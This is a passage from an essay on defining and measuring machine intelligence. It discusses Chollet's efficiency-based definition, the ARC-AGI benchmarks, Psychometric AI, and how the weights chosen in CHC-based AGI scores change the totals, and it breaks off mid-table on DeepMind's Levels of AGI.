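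The formula doesn't determine ν and γ. Goertzel's 2010 paper describes a way to estimate the quantities by observing a real biological or artificial system in a real environment. In *Toward a General Theory of General Intelligence*, Goertzel (2009) had proposed an "Embodied Communication Prior", which characterizes general intelligence in the setting of social interaction between beings with bodies. Goertzel wanted to avoid both excessive mathematical generality and excessive anthropomorphism.

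Observation is the more attractive answer because anyone can check it, but someone still has to choose which system to observe. Goertzel and Monroe, in *Toward a General Model of Human-Like General Intelligence*, argue that any intelligence with limited resources will have specific structures that match the tasks and environments it came from. If that is true, testing each system in its own surroundings would inflate their scores, because the honeybee would be tested on foraging and the chess program on chess. To compare the two, a tester needs one shared pair of distributions, which can't be found by observing bees and chess programs.

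### Intelligence as efficient learning

Every measure so far rewards performance, however the system acquired it. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objects that developers can "buy" performance on a known task by building in knowledge or adding training data. OpenAI Five, a program that beat top players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. It could use only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and within days of its public release, players below champion level had found reliable ways to beat it.

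Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a stated scope of tasks, relative to its prior knowledge and its experience. Averaged over the tasks in the scope, the score is roughly:

value × skill × expected [generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)]

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Value | How much the tester cares about skill at this task |
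| Skill | The level that the tester counts as solving it |
| Generalization difficulty | The share of the solution that the learner can't get from its starting knowledge plus the simplest program that fits the training examples |
| Priors | The share of the solution that was in the system before training |
| Experience | The relevant new information that the system received in training, relative to the length of the solution |

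Suppose two learners reach the same skill at a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.5, and both start with priors of 0.2. One needs experience of 0.3, so its ratio of difficulty to priors plus experience is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.3) = 1. The other learns more slowly and needs experience of 0.8, so its ratio is 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.5, half the first learner's score. A system with the whole solution built in scores zero because it has nothing left to generalize. A learner that succeeds in only some training runs gets credit for only those runs.

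The last three quantities use conditional complexity, as K(μ | D) does, but Chollet uses it to measure how much a learner already knew, not to decide which tasks count. Because the score relies on conditional complexity, nobody can compute it exactly, and it depends somewhat on the reference machine.

Chollet treats simplicity in almost the opposite way from Legg and Hutter. One of his examples has two labeled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. The simplest rule that fits is that positive numbers are true, but it mislabels a new point at −0.1, which is also "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. In Chollet's formula, a task contributes nothing if the simplest program that fits the training examples also solves the test. Legg and Hutter chose their weights so that an agent would do better on average by preferring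 the simplest fit.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* doesn't present this as the only correct definition, and the definition has odd consequences. For example, a system that could already do every task in the scope would score close to zero, because it would have nothing to learn. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about the definition, seems right that efficient learning is surely a sign of intelligence, but that it is doubtful the everyday notion reduces to it.

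**Human priors.** A fair comparison between people and machines needs similar starting knowledge, so Chollet lists what people seem to be born with. The list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology, and has four parts:

- **Objects:** Things hold together, persist when out of sight, and affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents:** Some objects have goals and pursue them efficiently.
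- **Numbers:** Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- **Geometry:** Space has distances, directions, and an inside and outside.

Chollet accepts that psychologists have not settled the exact list of priors. In his view, a fair test should use only these priors and avoid anything people have to learn, such as words or arrows.

Chollet argues against a universal scope for intelligence by comparing it to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and climb well, so fitness tests would show a general factor, yet the human body is useless on Venus and in almost all of the universe. Human thinking looks specialized in the same way. People are close to optimal at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but at finding the longest route they do worse than a trivial rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. They handle puzzles well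 in two dimensions, poorly in three, and hardly at all in four.

Chollet concludes from this that intelligence only makes sense relative to a scope, and that a human frame of reference is "not only legitimate, it is necessary". The examples show convincingly that people are not universal problem solvers, but not that a universal scope is incoherent, since Legg and Hutter defined one. Chollet's practical argument is stronger, that human-relevant tasks are the only scope researchers can meaningfully assess at present. When a simple learning algorithm tied with people on a universal test, the researchers did blame the test.

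### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet accompanied the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of colored grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The rule might be to complete a symmetrical pattern or to pick out the most common shape. The test-taker then gets a new grid and has three tries to draw the result with every cell correct. Chollet kept 200 of the 1,000 tasks private so that developers couldn't prepare for them.

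People wrote most of the tasks by hand. Chollet worried that if a program generated them, a developer could solve the whole test by reverse-engineering the program. Something close to this later happened with the small model that Yoran and colleagues trained on their own generator.

Early evidence on human performance on ARC was limited. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each task. Chollet also admitted that nobody had shown ARC scores to predict anything outside the test, and he called the hope that an ARC solver would be broadly useful "highly speculative".

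ARC-AGI-2 kept the grid puzzles. In December 2026, *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Yi-Chia Chen's system had scored 91.25% on the benchmark's private tasks, up from 24.03% for the previous year's winner, and that three other teams had passed 85%. A model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. A model that small is unlikely to have much general intelligence, so some of the score probably reflects how well a system fits this kind of puzzle.

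ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games, whose format Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. The agent sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colors and a set of legal actions. It isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work out how to win by playing. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes on each level with the number taken by people who were new to the game. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as they did.

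The best verified score from a general-purpose model was 0.51% in March and 7.78% in July. By December it was far higher, according to Faisal and to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*:

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that preserves the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

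In the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to. The other setup preserves the model's reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes alone tripled the score of an earlier model, GPT-5.6. The second setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, who also remember their reasoning from one move to the next. The standard setup is more useful for comparing models from different companies.

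ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. So the best AI systems have caught up with people at learning unfamiliar games of this kind. The scores leave out much of Chollet's formula, though. Counting actions measures experience within a game, but nobody has measured how much of each solution the models already had from training. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than the test assumes should not take it. Language models have read far more than any person, although the formula penalizes only knowledge that helps with the task.

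ARC Prize says the goal of the ARC-AGI series is to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When models close the gap on one version, the foundation builds a harder one. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas, should arrive in early 2027. Each version therefore gives weight to tasks that people can do and current machines can't. A low score on a new version is good evidence that some gap remains, but it doesn't reliably show how large the gap is across everything people do.

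### What remains of neutrality

Using K(μ | D) keeps Legg and Hutter's formula but abandons their claim that no species or culture sets the weights. A computer with D stored in its memory is still a universal computer, and a task's ordinary complexity on that computer equals its complexity given D on the original one. Choosing D is therefore equivalent to choosing a reference machine. Legg and Hutter's measure already required that choice, and a library of human knowledge is at least a defensible one.

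Two defensible libraries can still give the same tasks very different weights. Suppose a diagnosis task takes 30 bits to describe given a medical library, and a software repair task takes 45, but the lengths are reversed given an archive of computer code. With either library, the task with the shorter description gets 2¹⁵, or about 33,000, times the weight of the other. The choice of library therefore determines whether a system that only diagnoses scores far above or far below one that only repairs software.

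The procedure is still partly neutral. Once the tester has fixed D, nobody picks individual tasks, so it is harder to favor a particular system. Goertzel's formula protects less against this because the tester can choose any ν and γ, but must write them down. Chollet calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective" and asks only that every system in a comparison face the same scope and skill threshold and have similar priors.

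These rules treat all the systems in a test alike, but the tasks still come from humans. Chollet notes that people have been slow to see intelligence in behavior unlike their own, such as an octopus's camouflage. A measure conditioned on human records would mostly reproduce that bias, because those records shorten the description of a shop far more than that of a reef as an octopus deals with it.

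## Defining intelligence as passing every validated human mental test

Chollet designed new puzzles to compare machines with people, but psychologists already had many mental tests. In 2003 the AI researchers Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed using all of them, an approach they called Psychometric AI after psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits. They first defined an agent as intelligent if and only if it "excels at all established, validated tests of intelligence". A test is validated when researchers have evidence that it measures what it is supposed to measure.

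Bringsjord and Schimanski soon replaced this definition because intelligence tests leave out much of what human minds can do. Their second version describes a field that aims to build machines capable of "at least solid performance" on all validated tests of intelligence and mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. In one creativity test, people list unusual uses for a tin can. The new definition covers more tests but requires machines only to do solidly on them, not to excel.

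ANALOGY, a program Thomas Evans described in 1968, was a forerunner of this idea. It solved geometric puzzles from intelligence tests, of the form "A is to B as C is to what?" Evans expected such programs to become very useful, but little came of them. Bringsjord and Schimanski thought geometric puzzles alone were too narrow a target and preferred broad sets of tests like the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), which also includes questions such as why car tires are made of rubber.

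### The robot PERI

Bringsjord and Schimanski built a robot called PERI, with a camera, a jointed arm and a two-finger gripper, to work through the WAIS one test at a time. In the Block Design test, a person arranges colored blocks to match a picture. For legal reasons the researchers couldn't publish the WAIS items, so they demonstrated PERI on a harder commercial puzzle. It has four cubes with 24 different faces, and the solver must fit the cubes together so that touching edges have the same color. Given a picture of the goal, PERI works as follows:

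1. Record the pattern on every face of every block.
2. Divide the picture into pieces that might each be one face.
3. If the pieces don't match the available faces, divide the picture again.
4. Once they match, find an unused block for each piece and put it in place.

PERI took seconds to solve the hardest arrangement, while a clever person can take several minutes or even half an hour. The method works for any puzzle of this kind, but it does not help with the tin can. Bringsjord and Schimanski were not trying to copy how people think. They planned to move on to a test in which people arrange jumbled pictures into a story.

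### One failure is enough

Both definitions require a machine to pass every test. A machine that fails one does not count as intelligent, however many others it passes, so the verdict depends entirely on the list of tests and the pass marks.

Besold (2014), in *A Note on Chances and Limitations of Psychometric AI*, suggests the average human result as a pass mark. Few people would reach it on every test. If scores are normally distributed and any two tests have a correlation of 0.5, only one person in 21 beats the average on all 20 tests in a set of 20. With 100 tests, it is one in 101.

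A lower pass mark would let most people pass, but not everyone. In *Can machine intelligence be measured in the same way as human intelligence?*, Besold, Hernández-Orallo and Schmid (2015) give the physicist Stephen Hawking as an example of someone who scores poorly on some of the tests. A rule that excludes Hawking may still be a good target for engineers, but it can't be the right definition of intelligence.

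AI systems with uneven abilities fail even more clearly. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) gave much of the WAIS to six models from around 2024. The models generally scored higher than 98% of people on verbal comprehension and working memory, but five of the six scored lower than 99% of people on perceptual reasoning. The researchers left out Block Design because it requires hands, so these models couldn't take a test that PERI, a far less capable system, could pass. Newer models do much better on a harder set of tests by the same researchers, but they have improved little at spotting what is missing from a picture.

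The definition also depends on whether "all tests" means those available today or every test that anyone might ever validate. Under the first reading, a machine could count as intelligent and then lose that status, without having changed, when someone validates a test it fails. Under the second, nobody could confirm that a machine had passed them all. Besold thinks Bringsjord and Schimanski meant the first. But Bringsjord and Schimanski also told critics that they wanted PERI to solve tests it had never seen, which goes beyond any fixed list.

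The psychologist Douglas Detterman issued a similar challenge in 2011, offering to help assemble a set of intelligence tests for computers. A program could count as truly intelligent only if its developers hadn't seen the tests in advance. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, reply that the organizers could always find tests that people pass and current programs fail, but would have to replace them year after year. They compare this to CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated programs. A CAPTCHA separates people from machines without measuring the intelligence of either. This is a good objection to picking tests because machines fail them, but it wouldn't apply to unseen tests drawn at random from all the validated ones.

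### Passing with separate modules

Besold also objects that any list of existing tests is finite, so engineers could write a separate program for each test and add a switch that detects which test the machine is taking. The machine would pass every test on the list without being able to do anything else.

A module can be very simple. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines, written as an undergraduate project. It handled two main kinds of question. For a series such as 3, 6, 12, 24, it checked a few common patterns, including adding or multiplying by the same number each time. For incomplete words, it searched a word list. When it couldn't handle a question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the score expected from guessing, such as a quarter of a point for four options. They also retyped most questions in a form the program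 could read.

| Source of the tests | Number of tests | Average IQ score |
|---|---|---|
| Hans Eysenck, a psychologist | 8 | 105.5 |
| A.C.E. | 1 | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 1 | 84 |
| A Norwegian website | 1 | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 1 | 59 |

The program's average score over all 12 tests was 96, close to the human average of about 100. But two thirds of the tests were Eysenck's, which suited the program. If each source counted equally, the average would be 83.

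Even with this help, the program shows that an ordinary score on some IQ tests requires very little intelligence. It isn't a counterexample to Psychometric AI, though, because its scores of 59 and 60 would fail that standard. Bringsjord and Schimanski could say that this is why they want so many tests. But engineers could write more modules to pass those tests, unless some were tests they hadn't anticipated.

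Hernández-Orallo, in *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities*, warned that when people say AI can solve two problems, they usually mean that one system solves the first and another solves the second. A single language model can now take very different tests without a special program for each. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, found that six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people in the original studies.

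However, the models may have seen similar questions in training. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that training data is now so extensive that its overlap with IQ tests is very hard to determine. If they do overlap, scores could rise with more data even if the models became no more intelligent. Memorized solutions would then serve the same function as Besold's modules, and developers might not know they were there.

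### Necessary or sufficient

Besold and colleagues doubt both that every intelligent system would pass human tests (necessity) and that every system that passes them is intelligent (sufficiency).

Passing human tests may not be necessary for intelligence, because an intelligent system unlike us could fail them by not knowing what the examiner wanted. Many tests rely on spoken or written instructions, and in a series question the test-taker must find the "natural" continuation without any feedback. This problem matters less if the goal is human-level AI, which Besold agrees would eventually have to do well on such tests.

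Passing every test may not be sufficient for intelligence, partly because a program can be built solely to pass the tests. Practice improves people's scores only to a limited extent, so a person's high score usually reflects more than training. IQ scores are also hard to interpret for machines because the scale is based on a human population, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and there is no normal population of machines. Besold and colleagues ask what an IQ of 524 would mean, a score about 28 standard deviations above the human average.

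They still think the tests are useful if researchers interpret the results cautiously. Besold likewise credits Psychometric AI with giving researchers clear numbers for comparing systems and tracking progress, which the Turing test does not provide.

### What a human test measures in a machine

Psychologists can't measure intelligence directly, so they treat it as a construct, a theoretical quantity that they infer from behavior. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is said to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains two kinds of evidence for it. Scores on different math tests should correlate, and they should correlate more with each other than with scores on history trivia. If they correlated just as strongly with the history scores, the math tests might only be measuring a general skill at taking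 tests.

People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on very different ones, which psychologists explain with a general factor, g. A short test can therefore reveal something about abilities it doesn't include. Besold argues that a machine could excel at every test and still lack the general intelligence that the tests indicate in people, much as a person with savant syndrome can have one extraordinary skill alongside serious impairments. A strict behaviorist would reject the distinction between performing intelligently and being intelligent, but Besold replies that the tests might still have missed some part of intelligence.

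Dowe and Hernández-Orallo give examples in which a task's relation to g in people doesn't predict how hard it is for computers. Series completion is closely related to g, yet Sanghi and Dowe's small program could do it. Reading distorted letters probably has little to do with g, but it was hard enough for computers that websites used it to tell people from programs.

Machines seem to have their own general factor. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor explained 75% of the variation in 156 language models' scores on ten AI benchmarks. This partly answers Besold, but those benchmarks weren't human mental tests, and the factor may not be intelligence. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, suggest that such correlations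 might just reflect model size and the amount of training data.

Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three adapted human tests. In one, the test-taker searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already known to be empty. People scored 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 with a record of their moves. The models always had the record, but several scored near zero on the hardest version with images. People mainly had trouble remembering, while the models had trouble using information they already had. Across the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse under the same conditions as people. The comparison included just 11 people, so the human pattern is approximate, but the results still show that the same low score can have different causes.

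Before comparing people with machines, researchers need evidence that a score means the same thing for both, a condition called measurement invariance. Sühr and colleagues define it as requiring that test-takers with the same level of a trait have the same probability of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. The WAIS test of repeating digits probably violates this condition, because a person has to remember the digits, while a language model can copy them from its input. The human test stops at nine digits, but Galatzer-Levy and colleagues used sequences of up to 1,600 items to find the models' limits.

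Sühr and colleagues illustrate a statistical check with a personality test. They model each answer as

answer = baseline + loading × trait + noise

The loading measures how strongly the trait affects the answer. For a statement about being inventive, which is meant to measure open-mindedness, the loading was 0.60 in a sample of 470 people. Answers and traits are on a standard scale, so the square of the loading is the share of the variation in answers that the trait explains, in this case 36%. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait explained about 6%.

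Running one model 100 times is much like asking one person the same question 100 times, so the runs may have differed little in open-mindedness. Sühr and colleagues accept that treating a model as a population is disputable, but they add that invariance also failed when researchers gave the model different personas to create more variation.

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem by comparing 17 models' answers with their behavior. They used human questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, and practical tasks such as writing reference letters and recommending neighborhoods. The questionnaire scores correlated with one another as theory predicts, but they didn't predict how the models behaved in the tasks. For sexism and racism, models with worse scores sometimes behaved better. This is strong evidence against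 using these questionnaires on language models. It is weaker evidence against ability tests, because those require a model to solve new puzzles instead of relying on its account of its own attitudes, which can be misleading.

*From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) cautions that such failures may come from the testing method rather than a missing trait. When researchers inferred models' values from free-form writing instead of multiple-choice answers, the results largely matched an established theory of human values. Valid tests for machines may therefore be possible, but they would have to differ from the human tests that Psychometric AI relies on.

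Bringsjord and Schimanski could give up the claim about constructs and treat each test as just a task. A robot that passes Block Design can arrange blocks, but hardly anyone needs a machine to do that or to repeat digits. Psychologists use these tasks because they predict other abilities in people. Without evidence that the tasks also predict other abilities in machines, there is little reason to give them more weight than any other task.

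## Human ability taxonomies as weights

Psychologists have classified mental abilities as well as tested them, and a classification can be used to weight a score by giving each ability a share of the total. A machine can then fail some tests and still earn credit for the rest. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) did this with Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory, a hierarchy of human mental abilities. It gave ten abilities 10% each, and GPT-5 scored 57%. The theory is a good guide to which abilities to include, but it doesn't determine how much each one should count.

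### How psychologists built the hierarchy

CHC theory comes from factor analysis, a method that explains the correlations among many test scores by a smaller number of hidden quantities, or factors. Suppose a large group of people takes two verbal tests and two spatial tests. The verbal tests have a correlation of 0.64 with each other, and so do the spatial tests, but a verbal and a spatial test have a correlation of only 0.32. Factor analysis can explain these numbers in two steps:

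1. The verbal tests share one factor and the spatial tests share another. The correlation between two tests of the same factor equals the product of their loadings, which measure how strongly the factor affects each score. If the loadings are equal, each is 0.8, because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
2. The verbal and spatial factors have a correlation of 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.32. The general factor, g, could explain this if each of them had a loading of about 0.71 on it, because 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5.

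With many more tests, the same method produces the three levels of CHC theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) summarizes a common version, with over 80 narrow abilities at the bottom, 16 broad abilities in the middle, and g at the top. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, short-term memory, visual processing and smell.

Kevin McGrew, who later coauthored *A Definition of AGI*, created CHC theory by merging two earlier theories. One was Raymond Cattell and John Horn's theory of broad abilities. The other was a three-level model that John Carroll published in 1993, based on a survey of decades of factor analyses. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, almost all the major intelligence tests that clinicians give to individuals have since moved toward the CHC model.

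Psychologists still disagree about what the hierarchy means. Horn rejected g, while Carroll kept it at the top, so the theory combines two accounts that disagree about g. The four tests in the example can't settle this, because verbal and spatial ability could have a correlation of 0.5 whether or not a general ability causes it. Critics such as Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom also doubt that test scores support so many separate broad abilities once researchers account for g. Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC the most empirically validated model of human intelligence and refer readers to these critics, but don't discuss their criticisms.

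The theory may have faults, but nobody designed it to make a particular AI system look good or bad. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the fixed list of abilities as a strength, because a developer can't quietly narrow a list set in advance to what its system does well. The paper adds that evaluators still choose how to adapt the tests and weight the results, and should disclose those choices.

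### Ten domains at 10% each

Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure this, they adapted the CHC list, leaving out movement and touch because they wanted to test the mind rather than the quality of its sensors and motors. They also treated storing and retrieving long-term memories as separate domains, while the CHC version with 16 broad abilities combines them. The table gives each model's points out of 10.

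| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a probability problem about dice | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
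| Long-term memory storage | Recall the name of someone introduced yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two made-up words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Name the color of an image as fast as possible | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The weights are equal only at this level. Within reasoning, induction is worth 4% of the total and planning 1%, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, which is one of ten speed tests worth 1% each. Fluency in producing ideas, words and sketches is worth 6%. These numbers don't come from CHC theory either.

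The framework specifies tasks rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept that graders may arrive at different totals. The lack of fixed questions makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but it also makes small differences between totals hard to interpret.

It is also unclear how a real person would score, because Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores for a sample of people. They explain that 100% stands for someone who has mastered every tested area, and that a college degree wouldn't be enough to reach it. Many well-educated adults are poor at judging music or at mental rotation, so the typical well-educated adult may well score below 100%. A score of 57% therefore shouldn't be read as 57% of a typical human mind.

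Hendrycks and colleagues think long-term memory storage is perhaps the most significant bottleneck. Developers work around it by giving a model a very long input, such as an entire codebase, and using its working memory in place of long-term memory. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion" and argue that it is expensive and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. They say the same of models that search external documents to make up for unreliable recall.

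**Later models.** In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* still used those scores in November. The 57% is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do. GPT-5 got no credit for adaptation, the ability to infer unstated rules from feedback. ARC Prize's games test a similar ability, and a year later OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played them about as efficiently as people do. A new grading would probably give Astra more than 7 points for reasoning, but a higher reasoning score would be little evidence about its long-term memory.

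Public claims about AGI haven't filled this gap. When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, expressed a similar view. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that nobody had directly tested Astra on several proposed dimensions of general intelligence.

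In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, a coauthor of *A Definition of AGI*, estimates a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Khoja and Hiscott expect ordinary research and engineering to fix most of GPT-5's weaknesses, but think long-term memory storage needs a breakthrough. In a later note on the article, Khoja wrote that newer models had increased his confidence.

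### How far the total depends on the weights

Tripling a domain's weight triples both the points scored in it and its maximum of 10. Tripling the weights of general knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics gives GPT-5 115 points out of a possible 160, or 72%. Tripling only the weight of memory storage gives it 57 out of 120, or 47.5%.

| Weighting | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains | 27% | 57% |
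| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics count triple | 39% | 72% |
| Memory storage counts triple | 22.5% | 47.5% |
| Memory storage and retrieval form one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% |

If no domain can count more than three times as much as any other, GPT-5's total can range from 43.5% to 72%. Without that limit, it can range from 0% to 100%, because GPT-5 scores 0% in one domain and 100% in two others.

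GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 in all ten domains, so no choice of weights can put GPT-4 ahead. The weights also matter less near the top of the scale. If a system scores 95% under equal weights and lost all five points in one domain, tripling that domain's weight would still leave it with 87.5%. Disputes over weights are therefore likely to matter most for systems with middling scores and very uneven abilities, like GPT-5.

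Including sensory and motor abilities would make a larger difference. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (2026) also takes its list of abilities from CHC theory, but it gives half the weight to sensory and motor abilities. A system with none of these can't score more than 50%, however well it reasons. Both scores are based on the same psychological theory, and there is no way to determine from the theory which is right.

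**A stricter way to combine the domains.** Because of its zero for memory storage, GPT-5 has a geometric mean of zero. Fourati avoids choosing between this and the ordinary average by using a whole family of averages. For each member of the family, one raises every score to a power p, averages the results and then takes the p-th root. Take a system with scores of 100 and 25:

| Power p | Type of average | Result |
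|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 62.5 |
| 0.5 | Between ordinary and geometric | 56.25 |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric | 50 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 40 |

The lower the power, the less a strength can make up for a weakness. Fourati's coherence-based measure averages the results over all powers from −1 to 1. A system with the same score in every domain keeps that score, because all these averages are then equal. On this measure, GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%. Fourati used 58% as GPT-5's ordinary average, one point above the published total, but this makes little difference.

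The 24% hardly depends on how one handles the zero, unlike Fourati's geometric mean of 16%. If one leaves the zero unchanged, GPT-5 still gets about 22%, all of it from the positive powers.

However, a single zero has a large effect. A system with full marks in nine domains and a zero in the tenth has an ordinary average of 90%, but would get only about 38% on Fourati's measure. Fourati considers a case where GPT-5's score for memory storage rises from 0 to 30 out of 100. The ordinary average would rise by three points, while by my calculation the coherence-based measure would more than double, to roughly 55%. So the 24% mostly reflects one missing ability. That may be appropriate if memory storage is essential to general intelligence, but the formula would treat a zero for speed the same way.

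Fourati's evidence for the measure is that its 24% is closer than the ordinary average of 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles a model solves depends on how hard the designers made them, and there is no reason it should match an average of ten abilities. Easier puzzles would have made the ordinary average look better.

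When Fourati applies stricter averages within each domain, GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because the model failed the adaptation test. An ordinary average can hide a complete failure on part of a domain, just as it can hide failure on a whole domain, so a profile of ten scores may still be too coarse.

### What could justify equal weights

Hendrycks and colleagues say they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth. They call their scheme "one of many possible configurations", recommend reporting the ten scores alongside the total, and warn that a system could score 90% overall and still have a kind of amnesia.

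The result of weighting all abilities equally depends on how one divides up the list, though equal weights seem a natural default when nobody knows which ability matters most. Merging the two memory domains and weighting the resulting nine domains equally raises GPT-5's total to 61%, as does splitting reading from writing and weighting the resulting eleven equally. Both divisions seem about as reasonable as the original.

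The domains also overlap, so an ability can count for more than its assigned weight. Vision has its own domain, but it also matters in working memory, reasoning and speed. GPT-5 lost 6 points in visual processing and 3 in visual working memory. It lost another 2 in induction, where Khoja and Hiscott suspect poor vision was the cause. They report that on one visual reasoning test, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given the problems as text. If their suspicion is correct, poor vision accounts for 11 of GPT-5's 43 lost points, more than its complete lack of long-term memory storage does.

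Reynolds (2025) argues in *From Checklists to Clusters* that equal weighting is not neutral, because it is a strong claim that all abilities matter equally. Reynolds compares a slow system with one that can't retain anything. Equal weighting takes 10 points from each, even though the slow system can still learn and reason given time, while the other can never build on its experience.

Reynolds proposes the following weights instead:

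weight = λ × share of g-loadings + (1 − λ) × share of structural importance

The g-loadings measure how strongly each ability is associated with g in people. Structural importance is a judgment about which abilities the others depend on. The number λ, between 0.6 and 0.9, sets the balance between the two, and Reynolds wants evaluators to report how the score changes as λ varies. In Reynolds's illustrative example, reasoning gets 14% of the weight, knowledge and mathematics 13% each, memory storage 7% and speed 6%.

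With these weights, GPT-5 would score about 64%, up from 57%. The increase is awkward for Reynolds, who began by complaining that equal weights penalize a lack of long-term memory too lightly. The new weights reduce the penalty for a complete lack of memory storage from 10 points to 7.

I think the problem is that factor analysis describes how people differ. Suppose everyone in a sample can remember a conversation from an hour ago. They would all get full marks on a test of this ability, and scores that don't vary can't correlate with anything. Factor analysis would therefore miss the ability, although a person who lost it could hardly live independently. The method works well for describing differences among people who all have the same basic abilities. But a machine may lack an ability that every healthy person has, and factor loadings from human data can't show how much that matters.

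Reynolds partly accepts this, noting that g-loadings are correlations and calling the weights a starting point. Better evidence would come from experiments that weaken one ability in an AI system and measure how much the others decline. If disabling memory storage made a model worse at planning and reading, while slowing it down had no such effect, that would be a good reason to give memory more weight than speed. Such experiments would show which abilities support the others, but not how much each ability is worth to users or how dangerous it is. Hendrycks and colleagues note that some strategically important systems, such as one able to engineer a pandemic, could arrive before AGI.

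In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) argues that two well-supported inferences don't always combine into a well-supported conclusion. Psychologists may have good evidence that a test measures a broad ability in people, and a grader may have good evidence that a model passes it, but concluding that the model has the ability also requires evidence that the test measures the same thing in machines as in people (measurement invariance). Even in people, a factor loading measures an association between scores and doesn't identify a mechanism inside the test-taker.

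### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind has taken a different approach, which relies on percentiles. Its *Levels of AGI*, first published in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how broad its abilities are. A chess program can be superhuman but narrow, while a chatbot can be general but mediocre. Above software with no AI, the framework has five levels:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
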